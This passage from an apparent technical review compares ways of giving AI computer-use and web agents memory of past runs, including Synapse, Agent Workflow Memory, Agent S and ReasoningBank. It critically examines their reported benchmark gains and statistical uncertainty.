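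It is hard to tell how much of the gain over MindAct comes from the workflows. Wang and colleagues built their Mind2Web agent on Synapse, replacing its retrieved runs with workflows, so the agent also benefited from Synapse's way of presenting pages. That presentation alone had produced most of Synapse's gain over MindAct with GPT-3.5. Even random workflows from other domains came with a 6.2-point gain, which suggests that part of the improvement depends little on the workflows' content. In a direct comparison with Synapse, also using GPT-3.5, workflows raised step success from 30.6% to 34.6%.

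Few of the extra correct steps led to completed tasks. On familiar websites, the agent with offline workflows completed 4.8% of tasks and MindAct completed 2.0%. But Deng and colleagues could afford to run GPT-4 on only 50 tasks per test set, so MindAct's 2.0% represents a single task. On new websites, the offline agent completed 2.3% of tasks, the online agent 1.6% and MindAct 2.0%. On new domains, both workflow agents completed fewer tasks than MindAct. The paper's other headline figure, an improvement of 24.6%, is the relative rise in step success from 36.2% to 45.1%, although it is described in the conclusion as an increase in task success.

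The workflows mainly helped the agent choose the right element, which it did in 50.6% of steps on familiar websites, up from 41.6% with MindAct. Its score for choosing the right operation fell from 60.6 to 57.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent sometimes followed a workflow when the current page required a different action.

### Does removing the details help?

Wang and colleagues attribute the success of workflows to their abstract form. To test this, they replaced the induction model with fixed rules. The rules group past runs by their sequence of action types (such as click, click, type) and keep one run from each group. They then delete any action that could not have worked, such as a click without a properly written element number. This leaves a small collection of nearly full-length runs with their original details.

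On WebArena, the rules did as well as the model, with success rates of 35.6% and 35.5%. Removing details was therefore not necessary for the gain on this benchmark. However, the rules benefited from WebArena's template labels, which were used to avoid storing several runs of the same template. An agent in ordinary use would not have these labels. WebArena's repeated templates may also favour complete runs, because a stored run often fits a later task almost exactly. Wang and colleagues didn't test the rules on the set with one task per template, which would have been harder.

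On Mind2Web, where the tasks are more varied, the model's workflows did better than the rule-based ones, with 45.1% step success and 4.8% task success compared with 43.4% and 2.0%. The difference in task success is about seven of the 252 tasks, so this is weak evidence that abstraction matters more when tasks differ. The model also both divides runs into smaller routines and removes their details, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these helped.

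In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison on command-line tasks with newer models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave agents the same past runs either as a cleaned record or as a "skill", a document distilled from the runs that explains what to do, what to check and which mistakes to avoid. They call the record "workflow memory", though it is closer to the output of the fixed rules. Agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with skills, 55.9% with records and 59.1% with neither. Agents with records often ran out of time, apparently because the records contained long explorations and failed attempts. Agents with skills sometimes misapplied or ignored them.

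These averages include memories built only from failed runs. When all five source runs had succeeded, skills raised GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate on one benchmark from 59.4% to 75.5%, while records lowered it to 44.5%. On a set of 26 tasks, the success rate was 79.2% with skills but 47.7% with a short plan written from the task instruction alone, so brevity doesn't fully explain the benefit. Distilling past runs can therefore matter a lot, at least for command-line work, where a full record can be long and messy.

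The format of a workflow seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the code actions in plain English, so that `CLICK({submit-id})` became an instruction to click the submit button. On Mind2Web, step success was 45.4% with English and 45.1% with code, while task success was 3.6% with English and 4.8% with code.

They also tried replacing the verbal description of each page with shortened HTML. With GPT-3.5, step success was 34.6% with descriptions, 33.8% with HTML and 32.9% with both. Longer prompts may have made the model less accurate, and the shortened HTML often left out the correct element, as Synapse's short observations did. These results therefore don't reliably predict how a 2026 model would handle a workflow with accurate HTML.

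### Workflows as functions

Because workflow actions are code, software can also run them directly. Wang and colleagues tested a variant in which each workflow is a function that the agent can call as a single action, as it would a click. For example, `login(username, password)` clicks on the first box, enters the name, clicks on the second box, enters the password and clicks on the submit button, so the agent makes one decision instead of five. The agent also keeps the text workflows in its memory.

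The functions added little on Mind2Web. Step success rose from 45.1% to 46.4%, while task success fell from 4.8% to 3.6% according to the results table, although the text describes the two task success rates as equal. The agent called a function in only 18.5% of tasks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to models at the time tending not to use newly added actions. Learned skills were used more often in the newer *WebXSkill* (2026), where a GPT-5 agent called at least one in 70.8% of WebArena tasks, though skill calls made up only 16.5% of its steps.

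Unlike text, a function can also be tested by running it before storing it. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues had a model write functions from successful runs and then rewrite those runs to use them. They removed any ordinary actions after the last function call, because a final message with the correct answer could make a broken function look successful. The agent then repeated the task, starting with the rewritten actions and finishing on its own. They kept a function only if the judge approved the new run, the run called the function, and each call changed the page. The table shows how this affected results on WebArena's shopping website with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

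| What the agent received | Task success |
|---|---|
| Untested text workflows in memory | 32.6% |
| Tested programs in memory | 36.4% |
| Tested programs rewritten as text, in memory | 39.0% |
| Tested programs as callable functions | 40.1% |

An agent that only read the tested routines as text gained 6.4 of the total 7.5 points, and making the routines callable added the other 1.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from better routines, whether because of the tests or because models separate routines more clearly when writing them as programs. Programs did worse in memory than the same routines in text, partly because the agent kept trying to call unavailable functions.

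Functions are less flexible when a page changes, as Wang and colleagues show with a flight-booking example. When the agent types "New York" into the destination field, the website opens a menu of nearby airports, and the agent should then choose one, such as JFK. A `book_flight` function with a fixed sequence of actions has to specify the airport before the menu appears, and the booking fails if that airport isn't among the options.

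The text version of the same routine handles this. One Mind2Web workflow in the appendix enters a departure city and then clicks on `{best-popup-option}`. An agent that reads this workflow takes one action at a time, so it can look at the menu before it chooses an option. A function that took the airport as an argument would need to be given the airport before the menu opened.

Moving to another website causes similar trouble. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues describe a sorting function learned on WebArena's shop, where the options are in a drop-down menu. On Target's website, the sort button opens a sidebar instead, so the function doesn't work. Their agents usually noticed this and rarely tried to use the function.

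Systems from 2026 try to keep the speed of a stored program without running it unchecked. *PreAct* (2026) saves a successful run as a series of expected screens, each with an action, and checks that the real screen matches before it acts. If the screen doesn't match, the program returns control to the agent, which could then choose the airport itself.

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, instead build the choice into the program. Most steps in their workflows are ordinary code, but in some, a model picks from a list of options that the program can assemble as it runs. In the flight example, the list would contain the airports in the menu, and the program would reject any other answer. Their workflows solved every new instance of three kinds of task in AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps.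 But programs operate those apps through code, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a pop-up menu on a real website.

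## Hierarchical planning informed by experience

Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory give past experience to an agent that chooses one action after another. Agent S, from 2024, also uses experience to plan. Its Manager splits a task into subtasks, and its Workers choose the clicks and keystrokes for each subtask. The Manager uses narrative memory, which holds summaries of whole tasks without specific actions. The Workers use episodic memory, which holds summaries of successful subtasks with their actions.

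The two levels need different information. An agent planning to change a browser's privacy settings benefits from knowing which menu contains them, but it needs the number of the button to click only once that menu is open.

### From a request to a plan

In one OSWorld task from the appendix of *Agent S*, the user wants a spreadsheet column called "Seq No." filled with "No. 1", "No. 2" and so on. The Manager receives this instruction with a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and turns it into a question of the form "How to do X". The screenshot and tree let the question include details that the user left out, such as which program is open.

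The Manager uses the question twice. It sends it to a web search engine, which might find a help page about numbering rows. It also compares the question's embedding with those in narrative memory and retrieves the summary of a similar past task. The backbone model then merges the search results and the summary into one guideline:

$$Q = \mathrm{LLM}(T_u, O_0), \qquad K_{\text{fused}} = \mathrm{LLM}(M_n(Q), K_{\text{web}})$$

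Here $T_u$ is the user's task, $O_0$ the first observation and $Q$ the question. $K_{\text{web}}$ stands for the search results, $M_n(Q)$ for the summary from narrative memory and $K_{\text{fused}}$ for the guideline. The model uses the guideline to write a queue of subtasks, placing each one after those it depends on. It also adds context to each subtask for the Worker that will carry it out.

Narrative memory covers failed tasks as well as successful ones, so the Manager can also find out which approaches have not worked.

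### From a plan to clicks

A Worker begins by searching episodic memory. Its query combines the user's task, the current subtask $s_i$ and the Manager's notes on it, $C_{s_i}$:

$$E_{s_i} = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M_e, \langle T_u, s_i, C_{s_i} \rangle)$$

The result, $E_{s_i}$, is a summary of how the agent once completed a similar subtask. At each step, the Worker checks whether its previous action worked, analyses the screen, describes the next action in words and writes it as code. For example, `agent.click(41, 1, "left")` is a single left click on element 41. The Worker takes only one action at a time so that it can see the result before continuing, whereas Synapse could fill in a whole flight search form with one reply. A separate module, the Trajectory Reflector, follows the attempt and suggests alternatives if the Worker starts repeating itself.

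When the Worker judges that it has completed the subtask, it signals DONE, and the next Worker starts on the next subtask. If a Worker signals FAIL instead, the Manager writes a new set of subtasks based on the current screen.

The spreadsheet task shows how this can go wrong. The plan said to type "1" instead of "No. 1" in the first cell, and the Worker typed "1". It then tried to fill the rest of the column by dragging from cell B2 to B23, but selected the wrong elements. It kept trying to drag, although the Trajectory Reflector was meant to prevent such repetition. A Worker that keeps trying doesn't signal FAIL, so nothing prompts the Manager to correct the plan.

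Of the tasks that Agent S failed in a sample of 65 from OSWorld, 80% involved a poor decision during execution, 53% a click or drag in the wrong place, and 35% a bad plan. Many failures involved more than one of these errors. Better memories might improve plans and decisions, but they are less likely to help when the agent chooses the right button and misses it.

### Filling the memories

A module called the Self-Evaluator writes the summaries. When a Worker signals DONE, the Self-Evaluator reads the record of the subtask and adds a summary of the strategy to episodic memory. When the whole task ends, because the agent has either finished every subtask or run out of steps, the Self-Evaluator adds a summary of the task to narrative memory. No person checks the entries, and a subtask counts as successful if the Worker signaled DONE.

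Both memories are empty at first, so Agent S practises on invented tasks. A language model lists the 50 most common tasks for the programs in the benchmarks. For each benchmark task, it also invents a different task based on the same starting state. Agent S attempts all of these with web search but no memory, and the Self-Evaluator summarises the results. The agent then keeps adding to its memories during the test.

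The agent practiced in the same programs and from the same starting states as in the test, though it didn't see the test instructions. This is reasonable preparation for an assistant that will always work on one person's computer, but the scores probably overstate how much the memories would help on an unfamiliar computer.

### What the 2024 experiments measured

With GPT-4o, Agent S completed 20.58% of OSWorld's 369 tasks, while a simpler agent with the same model and kinds of input completed 11.21%. On WindowsAgentArena, which has 154 Windows tasks, Agent S completed 18.2% and a comparable agent 13.3%. *Agent S* presents the Windows result as generalisation without adaptation, but the practice tasks also covered the programs and starting states of the Windows benchmark.

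These scores are now of historical interest. They also don't isolate the effect of memory, because Agent S had a better way of reading and operating the screen too. To measure what each part contributed, its developers removed the parts one at a time and tested each version on the sample of 65 tasks.

| Version of Agent S | Task success | Tasks completed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 26.15% | 17 |
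| Without narrative memory | 21.41% | 14 |
| Without hierarchy | 20.00% | 13 |
| Without episodic memory | 18.46% | 12 |
| Without web search | 16.80% | 11 |
| Without web search or either memory | 13.85% | 9 |

Removing web search reduced performance the most. *Agent S* counts web search as a form of learning from experience, but the pages it finds record other people's knowledge, and an agent with no memory could use them. The two memories also seem to have helped, by about three and five tasks respectively. *Agent S* did not test a version that kept web search but removed both memories, so the combined value of the agent's own experience is unknown.

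With web search and memory, the hierarchical agent completed 17 of 65 tasks and the single-level agent completed 13. This gap of 6.15 percentage points is weak evidence, because the standard error for a success rate of about 26% on 65 tasks is already more than five points. Without web search or memory, the hierarchical agent completed nine tasks and the single-level agent eight. The pattern still suggests that a planner may be of little use until it has something to base its plans on.

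The developers also varied how the memories were built. Success fell to 15.38% without the practice tasks, but only to 23.08% without updates during the test. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the practice tasks, which makes their similarity to the test more important.

Another version stored full trajectories instead of the Self-Evaluator's summaries, and success fell from 26.15% (17 tasks) to 18.46% (12 tasks). This agrees with the later finding by Jiang and colleagues that distilled skills were more useful than records of runs. But these trajectories were unfiltered, and a record of desktop work with an accessibility tree at every step can be very long. The comparison therefore doesn't show that summaries would beat trajectories shortened the way Synapse shortens them.

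### Replanning after every subtask

Agent S revises its plan only when a Worker gives up. In another example from the appendix, the user wanted to delete any tracking data Amazon might have saved. The plan included an irrelevant subtask, updating Chrome, and prioritized it over useful ones. The agent started on the update and never completed the task.

In *Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025), the Manager rewrites the list of what remains to be done after every subtask, whether or not the subtask succeeded. It bases the new list on the original instruction, the earlier subtasks and the current screen. In one example, the user asked the agent to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", but the computer had no setting with exactly that name. The agent discovered this only after opening the settings, then replanned and found the right option.

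On a 65-task sample of OSWorld, replanning after every subtask raised success by 4.62 percentage points (three tasks) when the agent could take 15 steps and by 6.15 points (four tasks) when it could take 50. With differences this small, the evidence is about as weak as the evidence for the original hierarchy. A larger benefit with more steps would make sense, since a plan has more time to go out of date in a longer attempt.

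Agent S2 kept the memories and web search of its predecessor, Agent S, but Agashe and colleagues did not test what these contributed. They added specialised models for finding where to click, which allowed the agent to work from screenshots alone. With a limit of 15 steps, Agent S2 completed 27.0% of OSWorld tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 21.1% with GPT-4o. Agent S had reached 20.6% with GPT-4o. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better backbone model, although Agent S2 no longer used the accessibility tree.

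Agashe and colleagues used their hierarchical agent's Worker without a Manager for the shorter tasks of AndroidWorld, a smartphone benchmark, because they thought these tasks were too short to need hierarchical planning.

### Dropping the planner

Agent S3, from October 2025, has no Manager. A single model sees the instruction, the current screen and the history of the attempt, and it can change its plan at any step. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue that newer models interpret screens well and can keep track of a short plan, so a separate planner is unnecessary. A separate planner can even do harm when the agent keeps pursuing subtasks that no longer fit the situation.

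They tested this with GPT-5 on 361 OSWorld tasks, allowing up to 100 steps per task.

| Agent | Task success | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 | 48.8% | 73.6 | 39 minutes |
| Agent S2 without hierarchy | 57.9% | 41.4 | 19 minutes |
| Agent S3 | 62.6% | 35.1 | 15 minutes |

Removing the hierarchy raised success by 9.1 points, or about 33 tasks, and cut model calls by 44% and time by half. This is much stronger evidence than the 2024 result, in which hierarchy raised success by four tasks. The remaining gain came with Agent S3's other main change, which lets the agent write and run a program when that is easier than clicking, such as to edit many spreadsheet cells at once.

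Agent S3 seems to have lost experience memory along with the Manager. Its prompt contains the task, a screenshot, the history of the current attempt and the available actions, but no summaries of earlier tasks or web search results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't discuss this loss or measure its effect. If their version of Agent S2 without hierarchy also lacked the memories, the 9.1-point improvement reflects both changes, and some of it could have come from no longer reading old summaries. The result is good evidence against the complete planning system of Agent S2 with GPT-5, but it doesn't show whether a single-level agent would benefit from episodic memory.

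Agent S3 still uses written summaries of runs, but it uses them to choose among attempts at the current task, so they are not memory in the sense used here. The system can make ten separate attempts at a task. For each action, a model compares the screen before and after and writes down what changed. Another model call reads the resulting accounts, called behaviour narratives, and picks the best attempt. This raised success with GPT-5 from 62.6% to 69.9%, and a mix of attempts by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6%.

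When the system chose among ten attempts by the smaller GPT-5 Mini, it completed 60.2% of tasks using behaviour narratives to compare them, 55.0% using summaries of three to six sentences, and 56.0% using only screenshots. A short summary can leave out the one action that made an attempt fail. Agent S's summaries only had to suggest an approach, so the two results are compatible.

### OSWorld in 2026

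Agents without a separate planner now do far better on OSWorld than Agent S, which scored 20.58%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, compared with 72.36% for people in the original study. Xie and colleagues, who maintain the benchmark, class Claude Fable 5 as a general model, meaning it can operate a computer with prompting alone. The benchmark's developers repaired faulty tasks in July 2025, so earlier scores are not strictly comparable, but the repairs can't explain such a large increase.

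Intelligence-Indeed Agent has the top score, 90.2%. The leaderboard classes it as an "agentic framework", a system that organises one or more models into a workflow. Such systems can still raise a model's score considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% as part of Pointer Agent. But Pointer Agent can also run code, so we can't attribute the whole difference to its workflow.

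The leaderboard records whether an agent reads the accessibility tree, runs code or makes several attempts, but not whether it stores experience, so it is unclear how many of these frameworks use memories of past tasks. The code for one entry, Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, is in a repository named "muscle-mem-agent", which suggests some kind of memory. HIPPO scored 74.5% with Claude Opus 4.5, while other frameworks using the same model scored between 64.4% and 76.3%. An agent no longer needs a planner with narrative memory to do well on this benchmark.

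Planning may matter more on longer tasks. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, requires an average of about 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original, according to Steel.dev. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reports 73% for Sai, a newer agent from Simular, the company behind Agent S. Both figures probably include partial credit, because the strict scores that Steel.dev lists are far lower. These results don't show whether a planner or a memory would help, but tasks of this length would be a good way to test that.

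### Does grouping steps help?

An agent can also use hierarchy without a planner, because a single model can read memory text that groups steps under subgoals. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested this in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* with Claude Sonnet 4 on Google Slides tasks. They recorded a demonstration of each task and gave the model the same actions in different formats. For making a title bold and changing its size, the flat format is a numbered list of seven actions, and the hierarchical format groups those actions under "Select title element", "Apply bold formatting" and "Set font size".

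The researchers ran each task three times in each format and counted a task as solved in a format if at least two runs succeeded. On 43 tasks with vague instructions, such as making a slide look more professional, the model solved 76.7% without a demonstration, 86.0% with a flat one and 90.7% with a hierarchical one. On 42 tasks with precise instructions, no format made a significant difference. The full hierarchical format also included details such as what should be true before and after each subgoal, but a version with only the groups and their labels did equally well on the vague tasks.

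Agents succeeded on only two more tasks with hierarchical demonstrations than with flat ones (90.7% against 86.0%), although the paper's subtitle states that hierarchical structure "beats flat action logs". Of 129 individual runs, 113 succeeded with the hierarchical format and 110 with the flat one. The statistically significant result is the comparison between hierarchical demonstrations and no demonstration. Hierarchical demonstrations helped on six tasks and hurt on none, and flat ones helped on the same six.

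The difference between the formats comes from two tasks that the model solved without help but failed when given flat demonstrations. One task was to make a title and subtitle consistent. The flat list mixed steps for the title with steps for the subtitle, and Xing and colleagues think that this confused the model. Grouping may therefore prevent a demonstration from doing harm, and it is worth using because adding labels takes little effort. The study offers hardly any evidence that grouping teaches the model anything that a flat list can't.

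### Memory for each subgoal

The best evidence for hierarchy comes from *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which has a more flexible structure than Agent S. Its agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as bringing a pudding and a juice to the coffee table. The first agent starts with the whole task and can either act or split the task into subgoals, each of which goes to a new agent with the same choice. This creates a tree of agents, each of which sees only the part of the record that concerns its own subgoal.

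The tree also has an episodic memory, but unlike Agent S's it contains full trajectories rather than summaries. Each covers one subgoal, such as finding the pudding and picking it up. An agent that has to find juice can retrieve that example without the rest of the task it came from. The agents also share a working memory of where they have seen objects during the current task.

Choi and colleagues compared the tree with ReAct, a standard method in which one agent alternates between reasoning and acting until the task is done. The table shows the share of 100 test tasks that each method completed with a small and a large version of Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024.

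| Agent and memory | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no memory | 7% | 13% |
| Tree, no memory | 2% | 31% |
| Single agent, episodic memory | 10% | 26% |
| Tree, episodic memory | 18% | 48% |
| Single agent, episodic and working memory | 13% | 31% |
| Tree, episodic and working memory | 37% | 61% |

Without memory, when every task came with the same fixed example, the large model still did much better with the tree, so hierarchy helped it independently of memory. The small model did worse with the tree until it had relevant examples, apparently because the fixed example of a whole tree was too complicated for it to follow. Episodic memory added 16 points to the small model's score with the tree but only 3 without it. In Agent S, hierarchy also helped more when the agent had experience to draw on, though the differences here are much larger.

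However, the memory was well suited to the test because it came from successful runs on up to 250 training tasks in the same five categories as the test tasks. The tree was also slower, taking an average of 199 seconds on 19 tasks that both methods solved with a 70B Llama model, compared with 109 seconds for the single agent.

These results seem to conflict with Agent S3's success, but the experiments differ in several ways. Qwen 2.5 is much weaker than GPT-5, and a weaker model may need more help to keep track of a long task. The type of hierarchy matters too. Agent S2's Manager always makes a plan first, whereas an agent in the tree divides its task only when it chooses to. An agent in the tree can also specify alternatives, so that if the wine isn't in the kitchen, the next agent looks in the bedroom.

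Choi and colleagues tested how much these alternatives matter by limiting the tree to subgoals in a fixed order, which is closer to the queue in Agent S. The 72B model's success rate fell from 61% to 46%, still above the single agent's 31%. A fixed sequence of subgoals therefore helped this model, but half of the tree's advantage over the single agent depended on having another option when a subgoal failed.

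## The three forms compared on one example and in the same agent

Synapse, Agent Workflow Memory and Agent S would each turn the same run into a different text. Suppose a customer of a home-goods shop asks an agent to "request a refund for the kettle in order 4417, because it leaks". The agent tries the help pages first, but they only explain the refund policy. It then opens the list of recent orders, which doesn't go back far enough, and from there opens the full list. It finds a return link next to the kettle, follows it, chooses a reason and submits the form.

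### One refund, recorded three ways

An abstracted trajectory keeps every step in order and cuts each page down to a few numbered elements.

| Shortened page | Action |
|---|---|
| Links: Help (12), My orders (15) | `click(12)` |
| Text: refund policy. Link: Home (3) | `click(3)` |
| Links: Help (12), My orders (15) | `click(15)` |
| Recent orders: 4460, 4452. Link: All orders (31) | `click(31)` |
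| Order 4417: kettle. Link: Return item (58) | `click(58)` |
| Menu: Reason (70). Button: Submit (74) | `select(70, "Faulty")`, `click(74)` |

Synapse shortens pages but doesn't edit actions, so the record keeps the detour through the help pages and the details of this customer's problem. A model that imitates the example has to replace the order number and reason with those from its own task.

Agent Workflow Memory would look for parts that other tasks could share. A model might extract two workflows from this run:

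| Workflow | Steps |
|---|---|
| Open the full list of orders | `click({my-orders-link})`, `click({all-orders-link})` |
| Return an item from an order | `click({return-item-link})`, `select({reason-menu}, {reason})`, `click({submit-button})` |

The real format also describes the page and gives the agent's reasoning. If the model followed its instructions, it removed the kettle, the order number and the detour, and replaced the element numbers with slots.

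Agent S would write two kinds of summary. In narrative memory, it might record that refunds start from the order itself, that the help pages contain only the policy, and that older orders appear only in the full list. An entry in episodic memory would cover a subtask, such as opening the return form for the kettle, and include actions like `agent.click(58, 1, "left")` for a Worker to adapt.

Any of these texts should help if the next customer wants to return a lamp. If the next customer only wants to know whether an order has shipped, the workflow for opening the full list fits well, while the complete run also includes a return that the agent must not repeat. If the shop renumbers its page elements, the clicks in episodic memory go out of date, but the narrative summary is still correct. On another shop's website, the advice to start from the order may be the only useful part.

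### Separate choices

The three designs differ in at least five ways.

| | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | Agent S, narrative | Agent S, episodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit stored | whole run | routine of two or more steps | summary of a whole task | summary of one subtask |
| What the rewriting removes | irrelevant page elements | specific values and steps that other tasks don't share | specific actions | most of the screen contents |
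| Retrieval key | task description | website | question of the form "How to do X" | task, subtask and the Manager's notes |
| Reader | the agent | the agent | the Manager | the Workers |
| Failed runs | left out | left out, unless the judge approves them by mistake | kept | left out, unless a Worker wrongly signals DONE |

A developer can make each of these choices separately. *UI-Mem* (2026), a memory system for phone agents, stores workflows for planning a task and smaller skills for carrying out its subtasks, so a hierarchical agent can also use workflows. When several stored plans cover the same kind of task, the system favours those with a high past success rate but gives a bonus to those it has tried less often.

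Choi and colleagues, whose tree of agents reads full trajectories, kept the record of a subgoal if the whole task succeeded, even if the agent responsible for that subgoal had failed. Agent S instead relies on the Worker's own signal.

*CHIME* (2026) keeps separate memories for a planner and an executor, and tries to work out which of them caused a failure. In one example, an agent followed the planned schedule and mostly chose the right restaurant, address and items, but still failed a food-delivery task. The system added a lesson to the planner's memory about leaving enough time before strict deadlines, and did not change the executor's memory. If it had given the whole run a single label, it might have discarded good actions because of a bad plan.

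Hierarchical planning is thus partly a way of using memory. It determines which part of a system reads an entry and when, but it does not determine the entry's form, since a planner can read complete runs and a single-level agent can read general advice. Comparing Synapse with Agent S as published would change the agent, the contents of the memory and the part of the system that reads it all at once. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for testing agent memory, is designed to avoid this by varying only the memory system.

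### Workflows against whole runs

Wang and colleagues made the first such comparison on Mind2Web, where workflows beat Synapse by four percentage points in step success. The test set contains roughly 1,800 steps, so this gap is probably not due to chance. But workflows completed only one more task than Synapse, seven (2.8%) compared with six (2.4%).

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models in *ReasoningBank*. They proposed a memory of general strategies and tested it against their own versions of Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory. All the agents started with an empty memory and added to it as they worked through WebArena. They retrieved and added entries in the same way, and differed only in what they extracted from each run. The researchers excluded the map tasks because of problems with that website, leaving 684 tasks.

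| Backbone model | No memory | Synapse | Workflows | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

Workflows did better than Synapse with one model, worse with another and about the same with the third. To judge whether gaps of this size mean anything, we can estimate the standard error of a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ tasks:

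$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ near 45% and $n = 684$, the standard error of a single rate is 1.9 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 2.7 points if the results are independent, so chance alone would often produce a gap of two or three points. The true error is probably somewhat smaller because the agents attempted the same tasks. If two agents had different outcomes on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points. Neither calculation accounts for the fact that an early lucky success can add a useful entry to memory and so affect many later tasks.

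The differences between workflows and Synapse are 2.0, −0.1 and −1.8 points, so none is clearly more than noise. Averaged over the three models, the success rate is 44.2% with workflows, 44.1% with Synapse and 43.0% without memory. This test gives no reason to prefer workflows to whole runs, and is only weak evidence that either helps. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, workflows more than doubled the success rate of an agent that used the accessibility tree.

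The results for tasks that span several websites are even less certain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, workflows lowered success on these tasks from 10.3% to 3.4%, and Ouyang and colleagues cite this as evidence that workflows transfer poorly. But there are only 29 such tasks, so the agent completed one instead of three. With ReasoningBank it completed four. ReasoningBank's "notable gain" over the strongest baseline on this set averages 4.6 points, or one or two tasks per model.

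Workflows also lost their advantage on Mind2Web. Synapse had higher step success than workflows in all six comparisons, which covered two Gemini models and three test sets, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. But it was never more than 0.9 points ahead of the agent without memory. Workflows did seem to work better for the small open-weight model Gemma 3 12B. On WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, it completed 40 with workflows, 30 with Synapse and 32 without memory, though the ten-task gap between workflows and Synapse could still be chance.

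### What the retest changed

Keeping everything else fixed made the comparison fairer, but it also changed the systems being compared. Wang and colleagues gave the agent all the workflows for a website, whereas Ouyang and colleagues retrieved entries by similarity and by default used only those from the most similar past run. Synapse normally shows several runs. Ouyang and colleagues also replaced lengthy page observations with the agent's reasoning, so their version of Synapse probably lacked the shortened pages that had produced most of Synapse's original gain.

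Other papers use their own variants. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), for example, describes Agent Workflow Memory as retrieving the most relevant workflows from a library, which is closer to the retest than to the original. A baseline's name therefore doesn't reliably show which version the researchers ran.

On the shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReasoningBank's success rate fell from 49.7% when it retrieved entries from one past run to 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. The default of one therefore suited ReasoningBank on the benchmark's own tasks, but a different number might be best for Synapse or workflows.

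Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCOMPOSER*, measured the effect of selection more directly. They trained a small model to choose which past runs an agent should see, how many and in what order. Every method picked from the same ten candidates, so the contents of the store could not explain any difference. On simulated customer-service tasks, the success rate was 44.4% when runs were chosen by similarity and 50.8% with the trained selector. With a second agent model, the rates were 56.9% and 63.5%. The selector's ordering also beat four fixed ways of ordering the same runs by 3.8 to 8.5 points.

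These agents used much smaller models than those in the WebArena retest, but the gains of six or seven points from selection are much larger than the difference between Synapse and workflows in that retest. A form of memory that looks worse under one retrieval method could easily look better under another.

The share of successful runs among the selector's choices also fell from 45.5% before training to 35.6% afterwards. In one case, the trained selector chose a failed run that a rule keeping only successes would have discarded. The agent had miscalculated a price difference in that run, but the run still showed how to exchange an item. The agent completed a new exchange task in all four trials with this example and in none of the four without memory.

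### Strategies instead of steps

ReasoningBank stores short written items about each run instead of complete runs or routines. After each task, a model judge decides whether the agent succeeded, and the same backbone model then writes up to three items. It explains why a successful approach worked, or considers the cause of a failure and writes a lesson for avoiding it. Under its instructions, the model must not mention particular websites or queries, so that the items will apply more widely.

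Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. From the kettle refund, a model might write an item titled "Look beyond recent records". Its description could be "Recent lists may leave out the record you need", and its content could be advice to open the complete history before concluding that something is missing. The item doesn't mention orders or refunds, so it could also help in a search for an old bank statement. But the agent would still have to find the right link.

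Ouyang and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. A user of the shopping website wanted the date of their first purchase. The agent without memory looked only at the table of recent orders and reported the latest purchase. With a relevant item from ReasoningBank, the agent opened the full history and found the right date.

Overall, ReasoningBank raised success by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points compared with no memory. It beat the better of Synapse and workflows by 4.7, 6.2 and 3.7 points. With a standard error of up to 2.7 points, some of these leads would not be convincing alone, but ReasoningBank was ahead in all three cases. It also had the highest step success in all six Mind2Web comparisons. The main reason for caution is that its designers ran the baselines themselves, using simplified versions.

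ReasoningBank's items are also more general than workflows, give advice instead of actions, and draw on failures as well as successes. A version that learned only from successes did less well on the shopping tasks, so learning from failures explains part of the gain there. The rest could come from the greater generality or the phrasing as advice, and the main comparison doesn't separate these.

A further variant, MaTTS, has the agent attempt each task five times and compares the attempts before writing new items. This raised success to 51.8%, 56.3% and 48.8% for the three models, but it requires several times as many runs.

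Advice is also easier to extract than routines from some kinds of work. Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, where agents can type any command. They left out workflows because they expected too few fixed routines to recur. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents fixed 34.2% of the bugs without memory, 35.4% with Synapse and 38.8% with ReasoningBank. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 54.0%, 53.4% and 57.4%. Synapse again made little difference, and ReasoningBank's gains of 3.4 and 4.6 points are only slightly larger than the expected error on 500 tasks.

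### Keeping runs and summaries together

A developer can give an agent both a complete run and a summary. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared agents given complete trajectories, abstract "scripts" that a model had written from them, or both. The table shows success on the test tasks of ALFWorld, the text simulation of household chores.

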